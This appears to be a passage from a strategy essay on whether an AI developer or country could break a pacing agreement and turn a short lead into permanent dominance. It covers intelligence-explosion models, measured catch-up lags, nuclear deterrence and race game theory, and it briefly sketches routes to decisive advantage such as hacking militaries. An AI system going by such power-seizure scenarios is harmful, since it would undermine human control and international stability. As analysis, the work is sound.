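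At a steady pace of progress, the factor by which the leader is ahead stays the same. When progress speeds up, the factor grows, even if the rival is never more than three months behind. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an online post about countries that adopt AI late, compares this to the Tour de France, where the distance between riders grows downhill although they pedal equally hard. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI developers. If AI systems improve themselves, the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind widens, and a winner-take-all contest becomes more likely.

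The factor by which the leader is ahead shrinks again when progress slows. In this picture, the rival reaches the leader's present position three months later, whatever happens in between. If the leader runs into a limit, an 8,000-fold lead could therefore disappear within three months, unless the leader used it to stop the rival or to lengthen the catch-up lag.

### When research feeds on itself

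In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he thought would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design machines better than people can. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

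Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows the two possibilities with a simple example. In it, AI systems do all the research on AI software (the algorithms, training methods and data), while the stock of chips stays fixed. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. But the easiest discoveries have already been made, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is fizzling out.

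Now suppose that the second doubling requires only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half with each doubling, the third takes little more than a month. Each doubling is quicker than the one before, and in theory an infinite number of them fit into eight months.

The same condition holds outside the example. Let R be all the research ever done on AI software and S the software's capacity for mental work. Eth and Davidson assume that S is proportional to R^r, where r is the number of times S doubles each time R doubles. Once AI does the research, R grows at a speed proportional to S. The percentage growth rate of S is then proportional to S/R, and therefore to R^(r − 1), which rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires software capacity to more than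 double each time cumulative research doubles.

How far a rival falls behind depends heavily on r. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month, and the rival follows the same path three months behind the leader. If r is 0.7, the leader will have about five times the rival's capacity when the rival automates its own research, but less than twice as much seven months later. If r is 3, all of the leader's doublings will happen in less than twelve weeks, so it will reach the limit set by its chips before the rival automates its research.

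To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort put into it has grown. The research group Epoch estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve one type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson think such figures leave out much progress, including new capabilities and improvements made after a model's initial training. They raise their own estimate to between 1 and 4, though the size of this adjustment is mostly a matter of judgement.

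All these estimates come from years in which computing power was growing quickly. Researchers may have found better algorithms largely because they could run more and bigger experiments, and with a fixed stock of chips they might find few more. To allow for this, Eth and Davidson lower r to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the threshold. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming that AI has automated the research, hardware stays fixed and people do not intervene to slow it down. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

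Developers can find ways around a shortage of chips. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A developer would still have to train each new generation of AI, which can take months. If the first training run took two months and each later run took 90 per cent as long as the one before, an unlimited series of runs would take 20 months in total. If each took 75 per cent as long, the series would take eight months. Either could count as an explosion, but the slower one would give a rival an extra year to catch up or intervene.

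The time each round of the feedback loop takes also limits how explosive the process can be. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that capability cannot become infinite by a particular date unless the time per round shrinks quickly towards zero. Real training and testing will always take some time. Capability can still grow faster than exponentially with rounds of fixed length, because each round may bring a larger proportional improvement than the last.

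It therefore helps to count a lead in loops as well as months. A rival three months behind is one generation behind if a loop takes three months, but 13 generations behind if a loop takes a week.

### How strong the feedback is so far

AI already does a substantial share of the research at one frontier company. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company also reported in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, that it found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI.

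A company can hand over much of its work to AI without progressing much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that each engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code had become the constraint. If writing code takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, but the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

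Estimates of the overall productivity benefit rely heavily on staff's own reports. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, technical workers reported productivity gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, gave a figure of about 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of these gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. Scores on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce the results of published research, rose from roughly 20 per cent to near the maximum within fifteen months, but Anthropic acknowledges that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

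Cunningham and colleagues have estimated how far the feedback is from sustaining an acceleration without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has raised productivity by around 9 per cent since AI coding agents arrived. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be strengthening.

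Their other estimates help to explain the threshold. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 15 per cent, 4.5 points nearly double it. The process then roughly sustains itself, provided that each doubling of research effort yields another doubling of efficiency. If each point raises productivity by only 9 per cent, 4.5 points raise it by less than 50 per cent, so each round is weaker than the last.

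But the conclusion is sensitive to how much research yields. If each doubling of effort produced two doublings of efficiency, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, the threshold would be about 8 per cent, below the present 9 per cent. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's co-authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

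Progress below the threshold can still be fast, because companies keep adding chips and people. Progress just above it might look much the same at first. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which is about the whole economy, warns that explosive growth may take decades to show if the feedback is only slightly stronger than necessary. A developer could therefore cross the threshold without knowing it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, cautions that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

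Anthropic said in June 2026 that AI able to design its own successor without people did not yet exist and was not inevitable. A developer that broke a pacing agreement now would be betting that its lead would keep growing, although the best available estimate is that the feedback is too weak for that. If the estimate rises, breaking the agreement will become more attractive, and the developer would probably see the rise in its own data before its rivals did.

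### From capability to power

A huge lead in AI research would not necessarily bring a lead in anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve AI itself, from "broad" ones, which matter in the wider economy. A system might become very good at making training runs more efficient while its ability to run a factory or plan a military campaign improved much more slowly.

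In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead in AI could quickly bring dominance. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the two sides were roughly equal in numbers, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while killing between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis and destroying more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was.

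On those figures, however, a three-month lead is much less impressive. If ten years of military progress take one year, three months are worth two and a half years of progress at the ordinary rate. Armies have often been able to fight back against opponents whose equipment was two or three years newer. Aschenbrenner thinks months could be enough, but only after a rapid intelligence explosion. The leading side's first superintelligent systems might then win before it had re-equipped its forces, either by hacking enemy militaries to shut them down or by threatening enemy leaders with small drones.

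In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) reached a similar conclusion without assuming an intelligence explosion. He argued against the view that gradual progress spread over many projects would prevent any of them from dominating. He imagined AI as an industrial revolution running ten to a hundred times faster than the original. A lead of 0.3 to three years would then be worth 30 years at the old pace, which in the past was enough for one state to overwhelm another. The leader could preserve its lead by keeping its innovations to itself.

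The argument fails if imitation speeds up as much as invention. If everything ran a hundred times faster, a follower that once needed three years to copy a technology would need about eleven days. Kokotajlo himself wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of the original post's key arguments was "importantly flawed". The comparison with older wars is also weak because weapons are of little use without an economy to supply them. The German army of 1939, transported to 1910, would have had better tanks and aircraft than anyone else but no suppliers able to provide the parts and fuel they needed.

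Secrecy might become easier once AI does the research. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would mostly stop, because no human employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a workforce of AI systems. That would remove one of the main ways laggards catch up. But it would only help a leader that had already automated nearly everything and could trust its own systems not to leak.

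### Growing instead of conquering

A country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by outgrowing all the others. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, explores this possibility. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. But if an economy's growth rate rises as it expands, the leader's share of world output keeps increasing and might eventually exceed 99 per cent. Forethought stresses that these ideas are tentative and that the leader would reach such a share only if it tried hard.

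A simple calculation shows roughly how long the acceleration would have to last. In it, two economies start at the same size, and the second follows the same growth path as the first, one year behind. The first doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, with each doubling continuing to take half as long as the one before. After seven years the leader has grown eightfold but is only twice the size of its rival. To produce 99 per cent of their combined output, it would have to reach nearly 800 times its starting size before anything slowed it down.

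A small head start matters even less under ordinary fast growth. At 30 per cent a year, an economy that starts three months early is only about 7 per cent larger than one that follows it at the same rate. In Aschenbrenner's industrial scenario, growth rates reach tens of per cent a year and the leader's output dwarfs everyone else's within a decade. For that to happen, the leader must start early and the others must fail to follow.

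Even robots would need time to build factories, and the leader would need minerals, energy and machinery from abroad. The United States relies heavily on factories in Taiwan for its most advanced chips, and those factories use machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Those suppliers could demand a share of the gains or refuse to sell. If American companies built their robot factories in Germany, the output would count towards the German economy and the German government could tax it. To outgrow everybody else, the United States would have to restrict trade and investment that might benefit other countries, which would warn them and give them a grievance.

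The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The comparison supports the idea that a new technology can create large, lasting gaps between countries. It offers less support for the idea that a single leader will dominate, because Britain industrialised first but Germany and the United States later overtook it in output.

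RAND, an American research institute, describes the same disagreement about AGI. In one view, early advantages erode as rivals imitate the leader and reallocate their resources, and the only real uncertainty is how quickly this happens. In the other, AGI differs from earlier technologies because a leader could use it to entrench its position and limit its rivals' ability to compete. The calculations above support the first view unless the leader holds its rivals back.

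### Nuclear weapons

The largest military obstacle is that some of the losers would have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome this obstacle. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage the missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, gives reasons to doubt that a small lead could grow into lasting dominance. A state can protect its nuclear command systems from hacking by keeping them off all outside networks. Physical sabotage would have to succeed almost everywhere at once, because an attacker that disabled 95 per cent of a country's warheads could still leave it with 30 out of 600 for retaliation.

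The attacker would also have to act before its target noticed the preparations. Thousands of interceptors would be hard to hide, and a government that saw its deterrent losing value would have a reason to strike or commit sabotage first. Hacking needs the least construction of all the routes and is the easiest to prepare in secret, but it is also the route that isolated command systems protect against best.

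Experts disagree about whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, also raises the possibility that AGI would mainly give more people access to destructive capabilities. In that case, the leader would face more armed opponents, and lasting dominance would be harder to achieve.

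A nuclear arsenal protects a state from conquest more reliably than from economic decline, so its government might survive while another country took over most of the world's industry and trade. A company has no army, and its data centres stand on the territory of a government that can seize them. The company would have to win that government's support or overpower it before it could dominate anyone else.

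### Aschenbrenner's breakout argument

In arms control, breakout means abandoning an agreement's limits and completing a forbidden weapon before others can respond. Aschenbrenner thinks breakout with AI is too easy for restraint to last. If the race is tight, he writes, any arms-control equilibrium in the early phase around superintelligence "seems extremely unstable", because each side is tempted to race through an intelligence explosion and fears that the other will do so first. He would rather have an alliance of democracies build a healthy lead, use part of that lead for safety work, and rely on its position to impose rules on everyone else.

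For breakout to succeed, the defector must get through the explosion and turn the result into power before its rivals catch up or stop it. Suppose the defector gains a three-month lead and needs two months of rapid progress to become vastly superior, then another two to disable its rival's forces. By the time the attack is complete, the rival will have had a month of rapid progress of its own. It might still be too weak to defend itself, but the defector can't count on that. If turning capability into power requires building factories, it will take years, and a three-month lead will be far too short.

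Aschenbrenner's own account of security also weakens the argument. He says American AI companies are so poorly protected that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished automated researcher, and start its own intelligence explosion. As long as that is true, a defector's lead may last only until the next theft. The tighter security he wants would make American leads last longer, but it would also make breakout by an American developer more promising and give the Chinese government more reason to fear it.

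In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an AI arms-control agreement between the United States and China. He considers an AI treaty much harder to achieve than the climate treaties. But governments fail to reach agreements for many reasons, so the lack of one does not show that it would have collapsed because one side broke it to gain a lead.

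But fear of breakout can undermine restraint even if breakout would probably fail. As in the stag hunt above, an actor that prefers mutual restraint may race because it suspects that its rival will. Software progress makes such suspicions hard to rule out. Inspectors can count data centres and track chip shipments, but a software intelligence explosion could happen on chips that a developer already owned. Eth and Davidson think rivals would cooperate more easily if each could be sure that none of the others was moving too quickly towards superhuman AI. They would need ways to verify this without relying on trust, even though outsiders could not easily see the software improving.

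## Would rivals catch up before a lead became permanent?

Some researchers expect rivals to follow so closely that a developer that broke a pacing agreement would never get the chance to disarm or outgrow its rivals. Most of them also expect AI to improve gradually, which would give rivals intermediate versions to copy at every stage.

### The gradualist case

The best-known statement of this view is Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Futurists had argued for years about whether this would happen through a breakthrough inside a small group or a continuous acceleration across the economy. Christiano expects a continuous acceleration. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would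 already bring almost as much growth and military strength as the better one. Whoever then built the better one would face rivals with systems nearly as good.

Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by present standards. *Arguments about fast takeoff*, by Christiano, defines it as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growing by 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the present rate. In 2021 Christiano discussed the 2018 essay with its main critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One claim they discussed was that a slower takeoff means faster progress, since weaker systems would start changing the world sooner.

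Yudkowsky's standard counterexample is human evolution. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and is organized in much the same way, but only humans built cities. So a modest improvement can apparently have an enormous effect. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI developers try to make every version as useful as they can, so they should leave fewer large gains for a rival to find by chance.

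Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it about an 8 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. OpenAI and Google both announced systems at that standard in July 2025, within days of each other. The result counts slightly against Christiano's view of how fast AI would progress, but the timing fits his picture of close rivals.

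The economist Robin Hanson had made an earlier version of the argument in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He expected capable AI to need many separate innovations, most of which any one team would have to borrow or buy, so a team that cut itself off would fall behind. He also argued that farming and then industry each sped up growth enormously, but that the first farmers gained a smaller advantage over their neighbours than the first humans had gained over other animals, and the first industrial countries gained a smaller one still. Hanson repeated his doubts in 2014, in response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and in 2023. He still thought that one system could take over only if it improved far faster than all its competitors, and he saw little reason to expect that.

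In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations take decades to rearrange themselves around a general-purpose technology, as they did with electricity. If so, a developer with a technical lead would gain power from it slowly. They also think trying to keep capable AI in a few hands is futile, because so many organisations already know how to build it. They have since said that "normal" does not mean unimportant. Late in 2025 they agreed, in a joint article with Kokotajlo and other writers of the scenario *AI 2027*, that AI would stop being normal if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI in the near future.

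Gradual progress could still be too fast for rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but steep. In the model it discusses, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman systems arrive within another year. A rival six months behind would trail by a sixth of that three-year transition, so the argument that gradual progress prevents a permanent lead depends on how long rivals take to catch up.

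### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI tracks which model scores highest on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days. The increase in score from one leader to the next has also become smaller, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

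Seven weeks is a poor estimate of the catch-up lag, however, because a new leading model can come from the company that was already in first place. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then its o1 led for another 98, so OpenAI held first place for more than six months. On the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI also led from December 2025 until at least early June 2026, with four models in succession. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 then gave Anthropic its first lead since 2024, by a single point. Another edition of the index shows Fable 5 trailing by 0.3 points.

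A more direct measure from the same table is how long another company took to release a model that scored as high as OpenAI's latest leading model. Anthropic was the first to do so in each case.

| OpenAI's leading model | Released | Rival model that matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 days |
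| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (0.3 points short) | 47 days |

These lags of seven to twelve weeks are approximate, because each score has a margin of error of several points and most differences between scores are smaller than that. They still suggest that the nearest rival follows within about three months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared the best open model on each day from January to May 2026 with earlier models that had been the best overall. They found an average lag of four months if catching up means that the older leader is no longer significantly better, and six months if the open model must score higher. The average gap was 8 points on the index. The frontier rose by about 11 points in the eight and a half months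 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so 8 points represents roughly six months of progress, which is closer to the stricter estimate.

Even six months may understate the lag, since developers can train for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may exaggerate it, though, if the testers run open models through outside services that degrade their performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test that few developers are likely to have trained for, which involves reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

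### The gap between the United States and China

Every model to lead Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Estimates for a single model can vary nearly as much. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), ran its own tests and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out.

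CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw the results, and two of them were not public. DeepSeek's model came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three sets of school mathematics competition problems, but on one of the unpublished tests, which involved rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI combined all the results with a method that examiners use to compare pupils who have sat different papers. It estimated that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

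The lag also depends on the skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December in overall capability and one from February in hacking and other cyber tasks. A follower may therefore be closer in a militarily useful skill than its average score suggests.

A month later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi beat the newest American models in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). But the British and American testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber skills.

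Some very small estimates of the gap are based on which model's answers people prefer. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the difference between the best American and Chinese models had "collapsed to 2.7%". That figure compares ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The rating scale has no natural zero, so a percentage difference means little. A 39-point lead implies that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time, but they may not be able to tell which answer came from the stronger model.

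By late 2026 the broader estimates had barely changed. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models six and a half months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) estimated the gap at six to seven months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* and warned that it could grow to nine as the United States tightened its restrictions.

### How followers catch up

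A follower can copy what the leader has already found to work. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. Even when a method is secret, rivals can tell from a successful product which line of research to pursue, which can spare them the leader's failed attempts. OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length in September 2024 and kept the method secret. DeepSeek had a comparable model a little over four months later and published its method.

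Researchers who change employers take details of their methods with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and California, where both companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. Fewer researchers move from the United States to China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did six years later. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and give researchers less computing power for experiments. But a few people can be enough to pass on a method, and those who did return to China include the head of Moonshot and the chief AI scientist at Tencent.

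A follower can also wait for the job to become cheaper. A researcher at MIRI has estimated that the computing power needed to match a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. If a leader has G times as much computing power as a follower and the amount needed falls by a factor of E a year, the follower can match the leader's current model after

**log G / log E years**

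80,000 Hours puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. With a yearly factor of 16, the formula gives a lag of 12 months, and with a factor of 60, about eight. The real lag is shorter than either. The formula also assumes that followers learn of each efficiency improvement as soon as the leader does, so accounting for secrecy should make the predicted lag even longer.

Distillation may explain the difference. A follower sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers, so it can learn from worked solutions to problems it could not have solved itself. Toner (2026), the interim head of CSET, discussed reports of "distillation attacks" in testimony to the US Senate in April. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, summarises an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which found that the difference in computing power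 would imply a lead of about 13 months, of which distillation recovers roughly half.

Followers also get hold of the leader's hardware. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot distilled American models and trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Theft would be faster than any of these methods, and Aschenbrenner thinks it would be easy.

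Several of these routes depend on the leader's cooperation or carelessness. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by stopping distillation and the evasion of export controls. Anthropic would benefit from such a policy because it competes with the Chinese developers, but the low end of its range is close to the 13 months in the Institute for Progress analysis.

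### Why past catch-up may mislead

The lags are measured between models that outsiders could test. If a leader withholds its best model for three months and its follower releases everything at once, a measured gap of six and a half months is really nine and a half. If both withhold their models for three months, the measured gap is correct.

Developers sometimes have a better model than their newest release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Claude Opus 4.8 at the end of May. When CAISI tested how well each could turn software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent. Epoch's table has no score for Mythos Preview, so OpenAI's long run at the top may partly reflect which models Epoch could test.

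A developer that had broken a pacing agreement would have extra reasons to keep its new model secret, because releasing it would expose the breach and let rivals distil from the model. The developer would lose sales while it kept the model secret. A government project could tolerate that, but a company that depends on frequent funding rounds could not do so for long.

As the calculations above showed, a gap in capability can also widen while the lag in months stays steady. CFR suggests that the gap between the United States and China may already be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. Epoch's data on open models show a faint sign of something similar. The models' average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026, though a change that small may not last.

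All of these figures come from a period when people did most AI research. Once AI does it, the number of chips a developer owns will largely determine how many researchers it has, and a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could run only a sixteenth as many copies of an equally efficient system. But a follower six months behind would also have automated researchers, which could work on copying the leader's advances. Nobody has seen this kind of race, so past lags are not enough to predict how it would go.

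The lag might also shrink if followers tried harder. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and mainly wanted to use AI throughout industry and public services. A government with that aim has little reason to spend whatever it takes to close a gap of several months, but it might do so if it discovered that a rival was racing for dominance.

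### Catch-up by members and by outsiders

Defection is less profitable when rivals can catch up quickly, because a defector that is overtaken within weeks has little time to benefit from its lead. But fast catch-up can also make restraint less profitable, because a company that expects newcomers to displace it soon has less future income to protect, as in the drastic-innovation model above.

A small calculation shows how the two effects compare. Suppose that two companies share a monopoly profit of π a month. If one defects, it takes the whole profit until the other catches up L months later, and from then on competition leaves both with nothing. Meanwhile, an outsider could displace both of them at any moment, whatever they do, and on average this happens after T months. Ignoring interest, restraint is worth πT/2 to each company. Defection is worth πT(1 − e^(−L/T)), where e is about 2.718.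 Restraint therefore holds if

**L ≤ 0.69 × T**

If everybody catches up twice as fast, L and T both halve and the condition does not change. Members of the agreement can sustain restraint more easily when they can catch up with one another quickly, and less easily when outsiders can catch up with them.

Changes at the top of Epoch's index are weak evidence about T. Anthropic remained a frontier company during 21 months without first place. With a catch-up lag of up to 12 weeks, companies would need to expect only about four more months at the frontier to keep colluding on price, and they surely expect more. Any time that rivals took to notice a defection would add to the lag.

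T could be much shorter for an agreement among American companies to slow down, because slowing down helps outsiders catch up. If the members stopped entirely while Chinese developers carried on at full speed, a gap of six and a half months would close in that time. If the members went at half speed, it would close in 13 months. The agreement would then last only if a defector's lead lasted less than about four and a half months with a full stop, or nine months at half speed. Everyone could also predict roughly when the outsiders would catch up, which might cause the agreement to break down sooner.

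But if the leaders slowed down, outsiders would probably slow down too. Part of their present speed comes from distilling the leaders' newest models and copying their successes, and they would have fewer of both to copy. 80,000 Hours argues that China has kept up only with American help, so it is less likely to overtake a slower United States than people think. Chinese developers' record fits this argument, since they have come within four months of the frontier but have never led. The record is weaker evidence of what they would do if the frontier stopped moving and they had to advance it themselves.

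The calculation leaves out the prize of a permanent lead. Fast catch-up makes that prize harder to win, which should deter an actor for whom defecting makes sense only with a good chance of success. But with the largest prize in the earlier example, a chance of about 3 per cent was enough. Two years of short leads, all from before AI did much of the research, are not enough evidence to rule out a chance that small.

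Governments that try to lengthen their lead over outsiders can make a wider agreement harder. Dario Amodei has written that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" American companies have over China, and that democracies should therefore make this lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer, though their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. Tighter controls on chips and distillation would give an agreement among American companies more time before outsiders caught up, but they would also lengthen the lead the United States could gain by breaking an agreement with China. Anthropic says that a larger lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. But pursuing one would also give the Chinese government more reason to doubt American promises and to race while it was still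 only six or seven months behind.

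## Does fear of a shared catastrophe hold rivals to restraint?

If hurried development could cause a disaster that spares nobody, each developer has a reason to keep to a pacing agreement even when its rivals can't retaliate. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study when that reason is strong enough to prevent a developer from breaking the agreement.

Many models of AI races start from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Emery, Park and Trager, explains the set-up. Each team has some capability and decides once how much of it to sacrifice for safety. The team with the most capability left is certain to win. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the level of safety the team chose, and otherwise causes a disaster.

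Suppose two teams draw their capabilities at random from between 0 and 1, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If both know how they compare, the stronger team chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because if it were any more careful, the weaker team could win by being more reckless. With a lead of 0.1, the safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is nine in ten. The average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster is two-thirds. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster falls to one-half.

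Frontier developers that match one another's models within three months are unlikely to dominate one another. But in this model of an AI race, rivals cut the most corners when they are close and know it, so information about one another's progress can make the race more dangerous.

Emery and colleagues think the finding depends on an extreme assumption, that the slightest lead decides the race. In their model, a lead only makes victory more likely, and "decisiveness" measures how much more likely. When decisiveness is high, they too find that public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information. At moderate levels, the opposite is often true. Teams that discover they are far apart spend more on safety, because cutting corners would hardly change who wins, and this extra caution outweighs the recklessness of teams that discover they are close. Recursive self-improvement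 would probably make a race more decisive, since a small lead could grow by itself. Openness about capabilities might therefore become riskier as AI took over more of the research.

In Emery and colleagues' model, the losers' AI can also cause a disaster, which makes the race more dangerous. Teams that are behind tend to cut more corners, and each team is tempted to leave safety to the others, as countries do with cutting carbon emissions.

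In all these versions, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to its rival. These versions show how fear of losing competes with fear of disaster, but they can't show whether threatening to speed up would keep a rival slow.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think restraint is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. Others call it a stag hunt, where each side does better by racing only if its rival races too. The right model depends on how large the danger is and how much a second racer adds to it.

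*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models two actors who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. An actor that starts it gains 1, and a single launch does expected damage r to both actors. Conitzer works through two extreme cases. In one, the damage adds up, so two launches do 2r. In the other, a second launch adds no damage, perhaps because the technology either always ends in disaster or never does. He suspects the truth lies in between, so the table includes a middle case in which a second launch adds half as much damage as the first.

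| Expected damage from one launch | Second launch adds the same again | Second launch adds half as much | Second launch adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Both launch and gain | Both launch and gain | Both launch and gain |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Both launch and gain |
| 1.5 | Neither launches | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| 3 | Neither launches | Neither launches | Stag hunt |

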